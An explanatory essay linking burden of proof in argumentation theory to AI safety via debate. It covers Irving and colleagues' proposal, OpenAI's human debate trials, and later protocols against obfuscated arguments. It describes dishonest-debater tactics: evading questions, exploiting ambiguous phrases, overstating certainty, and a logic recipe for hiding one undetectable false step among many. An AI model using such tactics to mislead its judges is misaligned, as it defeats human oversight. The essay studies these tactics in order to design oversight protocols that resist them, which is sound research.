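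Walton and Macagno's main example comes from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If nobody persuades M, B gets what he wants, so A bears the risk of failing to persuade. Wigmore adds that B also takes some risk if he stays silent, because he cannot tell how strong an argument M will require. Walton and Macagno continue the story. A cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, B objects that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A answers that many other experts agree.

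The example shows that burdens of proof exist outside courts, but it does not answer Hahn and Oaksford's main point, because M has to decide whether to spend his money. If he were only curious about property prices, he could listen to both sides and end up 60 per cent confident, and no one would have a burden to meet. Walton and Macagno partly concede this by saying that some kinds of dialogue, such as negotiation, have no global burden.

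They also consider the objection that people in ordinary conversations seldom agree beforehand on an issue or a standard of proof. They answer that one cannot tell whether an argument is irrelevant, or a fallacious appeal to ignorance, without assuming an issue it was meant to settle. This is a good reason to look for an issue but a weaker reason to assume a standard of proof, since an argument can be relevant to a question even if no one has said how certain the answer must be.

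The local burdens are harder to defend on probabilistic grounds, since an unproven claim can still be useful evidence. Suppose M starts with a probability of 0.5 that the property is profitable and will invest at 0.9. Three independent experts each make a prediction that is three times as likely if the property is profitable as if it is not. Together, their predictions raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. If M had to ignore each expert until A had proved him reliable, M might end up with no evidence.

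On the other hand, M knows about the brother-in-law only because B objected. A challenge might likewise reveal that the other experts had all read the planner's report. Their agreement would then add little evidence, just as a second camera pointed at the same spot adds little to the first, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to warn against counting dependent evidence twice. A local burden can therefore be useful for getting information from people who would rather withhold it, even if M should not disregard what they said just because they fail to meet it.

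### Whose estimate counts

All these calculations need a starting probability, which differs from person to person. Gardeners knew well that yew is dangerous to horses, but the danger was obscure to the Dutch Supreme Court. Suppose the gardeners gave the danger a probability of 0.9 and the judges gave it 0.01. Under a standard of 0.8, the gardeners would require no evidence from the horse's owner, while the judges would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 396.

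One solution is to require enough evidence to convince the most sceptical listener. A likelihood ratio of 396 would satisfy both the gardeners and the judges, provided they agreed on how strong the evidence was. But if Ernie gives zero probability to the claim that trains can go fast, no evidence can persuade him, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Someone therefore has to decide which listeners the evidence must convince.

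Experts are the natural candidates for judging plausibility. Godden and Walton report that Rescher treats the standing of an authoritative source as an important criterion of plausibility, and that Whately also favoured deference to the most eminent people in a field. But Whately thought that experts are biased towards anything that makes them look superior to everyone else, and that this bias often cancels or outweighs the presumption in their favour. If two people are arguing for the benefit of a particular decision-maker, such as Wigmore's investor, the choice is easier because the decision depends on the investor's own estimate, whether or not it is a good one.

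Initial estimates are also less stable than the calculation suggests. Bailenson and Rips found that people's average rating of opening claims on a seven-point scale was 3.09 when they read the claims in isolation, 2.67 when the same claims opened a two-sided argument, and 2.50 when they opened a one-sided argument, in which every other statement supported them. Seeing someone argue for a claim seems to make it less convincing, so an investigator who measures plausibility before an argument may get a different number from the one a listener uses during it.

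A deeper objection is that initial plausibility may just be unstated evidence. Paul's claim about wheels is plausible because everyone has seen thousands of cars. An egalitarian could say that Paul still had the burden of proof, but other people had already met it for him. If so, Paul must not count the same evidence twice. When the 0.9 already reflects what people know about cars, reminding them that cars have wheels should not raise it.

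Other estimates have no evidence behind them. If the neighbours assign a probability of 0.9 to Bob having stolen the rake simply because they dislike him, then under a standard of 0.8 Alfred need not argue and Dana must. The formula puts Alfred in the same position as Paul. Treating them differently requires asking where each estimate came from.

Rescher would resist asking this every time. Godden and Walton cite a later work of his, from 1988, in which a presumption directly justifies some claims without any previously justified grounds. He compares this with treating people as innocent until someone proves them guilty. If everyone had to argue for every starting probability, the endless "Why?" questions would return, now about probabilities. But Rescher's comparison does not help Alfred, since a presumption of innocence would favour Bob.

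A judge could avoid the neighbours' prejudice by starting every claim at 0.5. With a standard of 0.8, Alfred would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and Paul would need the same ratio for the wheels as for the flying car. A less drastic policy is to start a claim above 0.5 only when someone could state the evidence for it on request, as Paul could for the wheels but the neighbours could not for the theft. Olga can still ask where the estimate came from, but once Paul mentions the thousands of cars, she has to say why his car might be different.

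## Where AI debate places the burden, and what happens when no one can find the flaw

Irving, Christiano and Amodei based their 2018 proposal for AI debate on the idea that a judge whose first impressions are unreliable can let the debaters continue until they disagree about something small enough to check. They picture everything that anyone could say about a question as a tree, with the answer at the root and each claim branching into the points for and against it. The whole tree is usually too large to show to a person, but a single debate follows one path from the root to a tip. They compare this with the board game Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but a beginner who watches two strong players finish one game, and can count the score, learns something about how good that move was.

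An example with prime numbers shows how the debaters choose a path. Two AI debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, have to say how many primes there are from 1 to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but Alice says nine. The judge can add and has time to check whether one number is prime, but not twenty. Alice therefore has to decompose her claim into sub-claims whose answers together determine the total. Bob picks the sub-claim he disputes, and Alice splits that one next.

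| Level | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 | 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 7 and 9 are prime, and 6, 8 and 10 are not | 9 is prime |

The judge divides 9 by 3, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming five primes from 11 to 20, but Bob would then have disputed that half. If her counts did not add up, the judge would notice. A debate about the primes up to a million needs only about twenty splits, and the judge still tests just one number.

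### Why truth wins under perfect play

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge so that perfect play in a debate of reasonable length gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes an extremely long time. It covers exact counts of very large collections and the outcome of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Here "fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time, length or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

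A single adviser can only help with questions whose answer has evidence that the judge can check. For example, an adviser who says that a large number is not prime can name a factor. An opponent extends this, because Alice's statement *x* must now survive every reply *y* that Bob could make. In symbols, she wins a debate of two statements if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice is right. Longer debates add further statements and replies in the same pattern.

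The theorem has three main assumptions: the debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes; the judge is a procedure that suits the problem and never misjudges the final position; and the debate can run to its full length. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Under these assumptions, the judge reaches the right verdict. If Alice's claim is false and her sub-claims together imply it, at least one sub-claim is false. Bob picks a false one and does the same after each later split, so the debate ends on a false sub-claim, which the judge rejects. If her claim is true, she can split it into true sub-claims each time, so whatever Bob picks is true and the judge accepts it.

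Bob's challenges therefore determine which part of the tree the judge sees, but not who wins. If Bob had gone first with his answer of eight and Alice had disputed it, he would still have won. Ernie's endless questions about trains would do no harm here either, because each challenge narrows the disputed claim until the judge can check it. The initial plausibility of the claims doesn't matter either. A judge who feels sure that there are nine primes up to 20 only has to be right about whether 9 is prime. Each debater still has a duty to answer, but nobody loses a true claim because they lack an argument for it, and the procedure never needs a default.

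For this to work, a debater who loses one sub-claim must lose the whole debate, however good the other points were. Irving and colleagues warn that human judges may find this rule unintuitive. The rule is also awkward when several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, as with Wigmore's investor and the experts on property prices. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only when the other debater has overstated it.

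### Where a burden comes back

If any of the three assumptions fails, a debater can lose without being wrong. Suppose the debate about primes has to stop after one split, when Alice claims there are five primes from 1 to 10 and Bob claims there are four. A judge who can test only one number cannot tell who is right and needs some other reason to choose.

Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. If Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to settle, she and Bob can play it, with Alice trying to delay the result and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable. The debater who says that a question is too hard therefore bears the burden of proof. Without this requirement, debaters could answer every question by saying that nobody knows. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded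 ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a case in which Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not show it.

The judge may also be unsure about the last sub-claim. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is on page 1,729. By naming the *first* mistake, she commits herself to everything before it, so she cannot then reject earlier statements one by one. The debaters can then narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check by its form without knowing what all the words mean. But Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

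A judge who is unsure at that point must still name a winner. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so the burden will probably fall on the debater who disagrees with the judge, although no rule puts it there. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions judges cannot judge.

Finally, a debater may be unable to find the flaw. Bob could follow Alice's extra prime down the tree because he knew how many primes each half contained. If he had known only that nine was the wrong total, he would have had to guess which half to dispute.

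### Rules against evasion

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with human experts in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

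Debates in free text did not work reliably, even when intelligent judges spent about an hour on them. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. A dialogue game with a short list of legal replies would not have allowed this, and the researchers' next format was closer to such a game. In each round, both debaters make a short argument and object to the other's. They may concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

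Each new rule was a response to a particular tactic. The first three rules in the table come from the 2019 work, and the other three come from a later version described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020).

| Tactic | Rule meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Ignoring questions and steering away from a weak point | Each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before |
| Choosing a misleading way to frame the problem, so that the opponent can only attack it | Both debaters argue for an answer, and they make their moves at the same time |
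| Changing the meaning of an ambiguous phrase | A debater can cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent |
| Making true claims that together mislead | A debater can dispute whether the claims in a round support the answer |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater must give up some of its score to choose the next topic |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the debaters' probabilities are |

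Krabbe's rules for metadialogues likewise let players dispute a move, with a penalty if they lose. The rule about probabilities addresses a problem that does not arise in his games. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts the chance at 99.99 per cent, a judge who simply rewards the better guess will prefer the exaggeration 98 per cent of the time.

Cross-examination is the most unusual of the new rules. In a sample debate in the 2019 report, also about the claim that there are nine primes up to 20, the dishonest debater says that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, this statement is true, but the debater has already counted 5 among the smaller primes, so the total is wrong. If the range excludes 5, the total adds up, but the statement is false because 7 is the only prime in that range. The debater can wait to see which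 part the opponent attacks and then choose whichever meaning helps.

Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent is attacking, so it has to choose a meaning in advance. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can rerun an AI system from an earlier point, but the human debaters had to use substitutes, such as going back and replaying the debate after an unexpected answer.

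In effect, cross-examination adds to the commitment store the answers that a debater would have given earlier. An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests why such commitments matter. Debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a computer program acting as judge. The honest debater won about 89 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but only about 74 per cent when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Barnes and colleagues show that cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle a class of questions called NEXP, which includes some whose supporting evidence is far too long for anyone to read.

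Under the 2019 rules, if no objections remain in dispute, the judge also presumes that each conceded objection was probably right and that there were no other obvious ones. The team was "pretty sure" that this was a mistake. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, so raising an objection is only weak evidence that it is good. The opponent may also concede an objection for tactical reasons.

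The judge also treats an argument as correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it, and this broader presumption proved more serious. It puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an argument for a claim is bad, whereas the challenge rule puts it on whoever asserts the claim. The presumption is harmless only if an honest debater can always find the flaw in a bad argument.

### An argument of 100 steps

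In one of the team's debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was fairly sure that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She could not say what was wrong with that argument when she played the honest debater.

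Barnes and Christiano call a false argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Exactly one step is false, and the conclusion depends on it. Bob knows for other reasons that the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument has a flaw, but neither he nor Alice knows where it is. The judge has time to check only one step.

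| Rule | Alice's false argument | A true argument of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| It stands unless Bob shows a flaw | Wins 99 times in 100, because Bob has to guess | Wins |
| It fails unless Alice shows every step | Loses | Loses, because the judge cannot check every step |
| The judge checks one step at random | Wins 99 times in 100 | Wins |

None of these rules separates the two arguments well. A random check that finds no mistake favours the argument by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A judge who began at 0.5 would end at 0.5025. To reach a standard of 0.8, the judge would have to check 75 steps without finding a flaw, and to reach 0.95, 95 steps. By then the judge has read nearly the whole argument, so the debate has saved the judge almost no work.

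Changing who has the burden doesn't help either. If Bob has it, he loses because he cannot name the false step. If Alice has it, a dishonest Bob can defeat her true arguments by insisting there must be a mistake somewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says an obfuscated argument can "force a draw". That accurately describes what the two debaters can show, but Alice wins under the 2019 default.

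Such arguments would matter less if they were hard to construct, but Barnes and Christiano give a simple recipe in formal logic. To defend a claim *P*, Alice picks an unrelated statement *B* that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and splits *P* into two sub-claims:

1. If *B*, then *P*.
2. If (1) is true, then *P*.

Together these two sub-claims imply *P*. If *P* is true, both are true. If *P* is false, exactly one is false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. Nobody knows whether *B* is true, so nobody knows which sub-claim is false. Alice can split each sub-claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, and if *P* is false, exactly one of them is false.

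A dishonest debater can also hide errors in a count. In an example by Barnes and colleagues, neither debater can count the primes in a large range exactly, but both have good estimates and can count small blocks. The dishonest debater gives a total that is slightly too high and spreads the excess over the range. If the total is too high by eight and there are 1,024 blocks, the honest debater, Bob, needs ten splits to reach a single block. He has to guess which half to pursue at each split, and on average he loses half of the remaining errors each time. He will reach a block that contains an error in only about one debate in 128.

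A judge cannot reliably recognise these arguments by their style, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments about physics, they had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. The debaters disagreed so little about the smallest claims that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. The judge also cannot require debaters to give the reasoning that actually convinced them, because an expert may rely on intuitions from long experience and would have to replace them with a longer argument for a layperson.

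The judge could also ask whether Bob would have found a flaw if there were one. As with Hahn and Oaksford's drug tests, finding nothing is good evidence only if the search usually works. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. The honest debater proves that it has factors by giving a test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Neither debater can find a mistake in the other's argument. But a proof about a standard test is fairly easy to check, so finding no mistake in it is evidence that it is correct, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 are extremely hard to find. A judge who understood this would favour the honest debater, so Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. They worry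 about cases in which the honest debater cannot explain to the judge which kind of search is likely to succeed.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the arguments may be easier to refute than they thought. Still, the recipe in logic does not depend on skill at physics. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions they could have verified by writing out an argument in full and checking it, possibly with random sampling. Debate about a longer argument would be reliable only if the argument could survive a few errors, because random checks can test a conclusion that fails only when there are many flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described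 the search for a way around the problem as active research.

### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power, so it does not show that a real one could win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop this assumption for tasks in which a debater can write out the whole argument. Their simplest protocol has three moves:

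1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. If she has made no mistakes, any step he challenges will turn out to be correct. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to solve the problem once, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge asks a person at most one question, however long the argument is. For a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, a lawyer would have to read only the disputed passage.

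An argument with one false step in 100 fails under this protocol because Bob can check all 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict what a person would say about any step. The burden still falls on the objector. After training, no person judges the debates, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. But this burden is fairer than the one in the 2019 rules because Bob has everything he needs to meet it. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for leaving the burden on the Schaffers, who had a right to see the school's records.

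People do not always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice predicts how they will split. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study because she expects three-quarters of raters to find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and Bob wins otherwise. The proof guarantees the honest side only a 60 per cent chance of winning, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance.

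This version depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the raters' answers. If the probability of every answer shifts slightly, the probability of the final result may shift by up to *K* times as much. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*². In a chain of 100 essential steps, *K* can be close to 100, which makes *K*² close to 10,000, far more than the 100 answers needed to check every step. The protocol as printed also has such large constants that it would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even if *K* were 1. The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the task, but nobody could run the protocol with those numbers.

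The theorems do not cover two kinds of task. The first is tasks where people misjudge some of the steps. The protocols treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when that judgement is wrong on some questions. The second is tasks that an AI system can do but cannot explain in a manageable number of steps that people can check. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), gives the example of a system that has learned quick methods from all its training data. Justifying its answer to a person might take an argument about as long as the data.

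The obvious solution is to go back to exploring a single path, but this fails when neither debater knows whether some of the steps are true. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 100 large steps that make sense to an AI system, each made up of 100 small steps that a person could check. She writes out the large steps, Bob picks one, and she writes out the small steps inside it, for a total of 200 steps instead of 10,000. But Alice can make up the answers for large steps that neither debater knows to be true or false. Bob then doesn't know which step to pick, and would have to work through all 10,000 small steps to find out.

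One option in the same post is to make Alice show that she can do the kind of step she relies on. If she claims to know that a large number has no factors in a certain range, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If the copy cannot answer, Alice probably didn't know the answer in the debate either. This gives Alice a burden of production that she can meet only if she has the ability she claims. The test works only if Bob can invent problems that look just like the ones in the debate and whose answers he knows. The post gives an example where he cannot, using certain problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Making up one of these problems together with its answer is as hard as solving one.

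Both the 2019 default and the doubly-efficient protocol require Bob to say exactly where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead lets him give a probability for each sub-claim, which he can do without knowing which one is false.

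## Debate protocols that reject fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover, who splits claims into sub-claims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how probable each one is. Alice, not Bob, picks the sub-claim to pursue, and she gains only if she can say how Bob's estimate is wrong. A debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, has these steps:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
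2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. Later estimates can depend on the answers to earlier sub-claims, so he need not count two experts who read the same report as separate evidence.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction she named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
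5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 for that sub-claim, with higher stakes.
6. Once a sub-claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and Bob's last estimate has to stand comparison with the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small starting reward, on average proportional to the probability Bob initially assigned to her answer.

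Suppose Alice says, correctly, that a drug works, and Bob gives this a probability of 0.3. She says that 0.3 is too low and cites three trials, any two of which would be enough to support the claim. If Bob gives each trial an independent probability of 0.9, the implied probability that the drug works is 0.972, and Alice gains 0.672 times the stake. To stay consistent with 0.3, Bob would have to give each trial a probability of about 0.36. Alice would then pick a trial and say that 0.36 is too low. If the judge reads the trial and finds it sound, Bob is off by 0.64 in the round with the highest stakes.

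Now suppose Alice gives the obfuscated argument with one false step hidden among 100. Bob says that each step has a probability of 0.99 and that exactly one of them is false, so the conclusion has a probability of zero. These estimates are consistent, and Alice gains nothing at step 4. Whichever step she picks, she must say in which direction 0.99 is wrong. If she says that it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, and

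0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying that it is too high doesn't help either. Alice nearly always won with this argument under the 2019 rules, but here she gains nothing from it, because she is the one who must show an error and she doesn't know where one is.

### How Bob's estimates differ from initial plausibility

The earlier argument about plausibility raised the question of whose estimate counts. The neighbours whose dislike led them to put the theft of the rake at 0.9 faced no penalty for being wrong. Bob is penalised for any error that Alice can predict, so he has a reason to base his estimates on evidence. The judge's first impression of the main claim does not affect the score.

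The protocol also doesn't need a list of claims that are exempt from challenge. If one of Alice's sub-claims is that cars have wheels, Bob can assign it a probability of 0.999, and neither of them then has much to gain by discussing it. Endless "Why?" questions like Ernie's can't arise either, because the estimator never chooses the topic.

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot beat them. If a sub-claim is that some huge number is prime, and neither debater can tell, 0.5 may be a perfectly good estimate even though the number is either prime or not. The estimates therefore reflect what the debaters know, which may be less than the truth. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to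 know what Alice knows, which is more plausible if both are copies of the same model. A stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### Stability, and what the protocol guarantees

Bob can use the same estimates against a *true* argument of 100 essential steps. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.01 on each step. Honest Alice can win on any step she picks, but winning by 0.01 does little to make up for a false estimate of the whole claim unless the stakes have risen very steeply.

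Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if she can split her claims in a stable way. A split has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in each sub-claim's probability causes an error of at most ρε in the conclusion's probability, so a smaller ρ means a more stable split. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100.

The conclusion from the three drug trials fails if at least two of them fail, so its probability of failing depends on whether the trials tend to fail together. If Bob gives each trial a 0.1 probability of failing and treats the trials as independent, the conclusion fails with probability 0.028. If he says that they fail in pairs, with probability 0.05 for each pair, each trial still fails with probability 0.1, but the conclusion fails with probability 0.15. The original definition required ρ to be below 1 and limited Bob's error on each sub-claim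 whatever the earlier answers were, which keeps the conclusion's probability of failing close to 0.028. A later version of the paper limits only the overall error on each sub-claim. This allows failures in pairs, so the three trials have a ρ of 1.5.

In the later version, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, the starting reward is 1/256 of the final stake. The guarantee then has two parts:

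- If Alice has a stable way to split her claims and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/256, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice adopts, some strategy for Bob holds her average payoff to about 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can shrink the error hidden in "about" by using more computing power.

If Alice is right on 90 per cent of the questions, she can therefore earn only about nine-tenths of what she would earn by always being right. The second part doesn't require stability. Without stability, true arguments may lose but false ones still do badly, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs it to be useful but not to be safe.

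The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie about a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on hers. Honesty is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. If Bob falls behind in training, the theorem no longer guarantees much about what Alice can get away with.

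It is also unclear how to train such a Bob. The proof uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every possible set of answers, searches for a way Alice could beat those probabilities, corrects them, and repeats. The number of corrections is small enough that a compact Bob must exist, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on Bob's size also grows at least as fast as 2²*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. Ten sub-claims contribute a factor of about a million, and 99 would make the bound impractically large.

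Alice can make an unstable argument stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. In a code review, she might supply many tests instead of defending every line. But a single bug that none of the tests trigger could make them all misleading. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, and if Alice relies on voting, both safety and usefulness depend on that independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge with three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent.

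Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples of obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she noted that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can easily defeat the obfuscated ones if it may also reject the honest ones. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. That seems right, although the result does establish that a dishonest Alice need not profit from a flaw nobody can find.

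### Testing the structure of the argument

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen replaced Bob's probabilities with a calculation. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a rule, agreed at the start, for getting from the answers on the sub-claims to an answer on the claim, such as "yes if most of the sub-claims are true". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim and answers every sub-claim. If her answers do not lead to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
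2. Bob works out how sensitive her split is to mistakes. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the next round is about that one.

At the end, the judge answers the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The main example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concerns a research paper by an AI system. Alice has to defend a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers qualify and she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having an opinion about any of them, and he has at least a 17 in 66 chance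 (about 26 per cent) of picking one she was wrong about.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false answer could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. Sensitivity is one divided by the chance Bob can guarantee himself, so it is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second. With a limit of 4, Alice's first argument goes forward and her second loses immediately.

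The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many parts of an input a computer must read to know the value of a function. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if changing all of them would reverse the conclusion. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) starts from a simpler count, the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. Among the 66 papers there is room for three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. The fractional version lets blocks overlap, provided that each has a weight and that no single answer belongs to blocks with a total weight above 1. With *f* for the agreed rule, *z* for Alice's answers and *w_B* for the weight of block *B*, it is the solution of a linear program:

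maximise the sum of *w_B* over all sensitive blocks *B* of *f* at *z*,

subject to *w_B* ≥ 0 for every *B*, and for every sub-claim *i*, the sum of *w_B* over the blocks that contain *i* ≤ 1.

For the 66 papers, giving equal weight to every block of 17 produces a total of 66/17.

These weights describe how a liar can best hide mistakes. The liar would multiply each weight by a small number ε and make the corresponding block false with that probability. Each answer would then be wrong with probability at most ε, but the conclusion would be wrong with probability ρε, where ρ is the total weight. The later definition of stability uses the same ρ, so the two protocols suit exactly the same arguments.

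Bob needs a second linear program, which always has the same solution. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits Tal with proving this equality in 2013. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* so as to

minimise the sum of *tᵢ* over all sub-claims *i*,

subject to *tᵢ* ≥ 0 for every *i*, and the sum of *tᵢ* over the answers in *B* ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

He then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. For the papers, the weight is 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest. The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice claims that a car is safe because its brakes work and at least two of its three crash tests went well. The brakes get a weight of 1 and each test gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob asks about the brakes 40 per cent of the time and about each test 20 per cent of the time. If Alice is lying about the brakes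 or about two of the tests, he catches her at least 40 per cent of the time.

The table gives results for several kinds of argument with one level of splitting. In the last column, Bob draws sub-claims with replacement.

| Alice's argument | False answers needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Random checks for a 99 per cent chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 statements is true, and she names one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
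| 99 of 99 papers support a majority verdict | 50 | 1.98 | 7 |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | 228 |
| All of 100 statements are true | 1 | 100 | 459 |

One false answer is enough to reverse the conclusion in both the first and last rows, but Bob can find it more easily in the first because he knows where to look. In the last two rows, he would do better to check every relevant answer once than to keep drawing at random.

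### Why the protocol works, and why no other can do much better

The soundness proof follows a false claim down the tree. If Alice's answers lead to a false conclusion under a correct rule, at least one of them is false. Correcting all the false answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, since otherwise Alice would already have lost. Bob's draw therefore lands on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies.

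If a debater starts with a false claim, then after *d* rounds she is still defending a falsehood, or has already lost, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, this bound is 1/64. One run is a weak test, but 293 runs catch a false claim at least 99 per cent of the time, because (63/64)²⁹³ is under 0.01. If each split has 99 parts, the tree has 970,299 final sub-claims, and the judge checks at most 293 of them.

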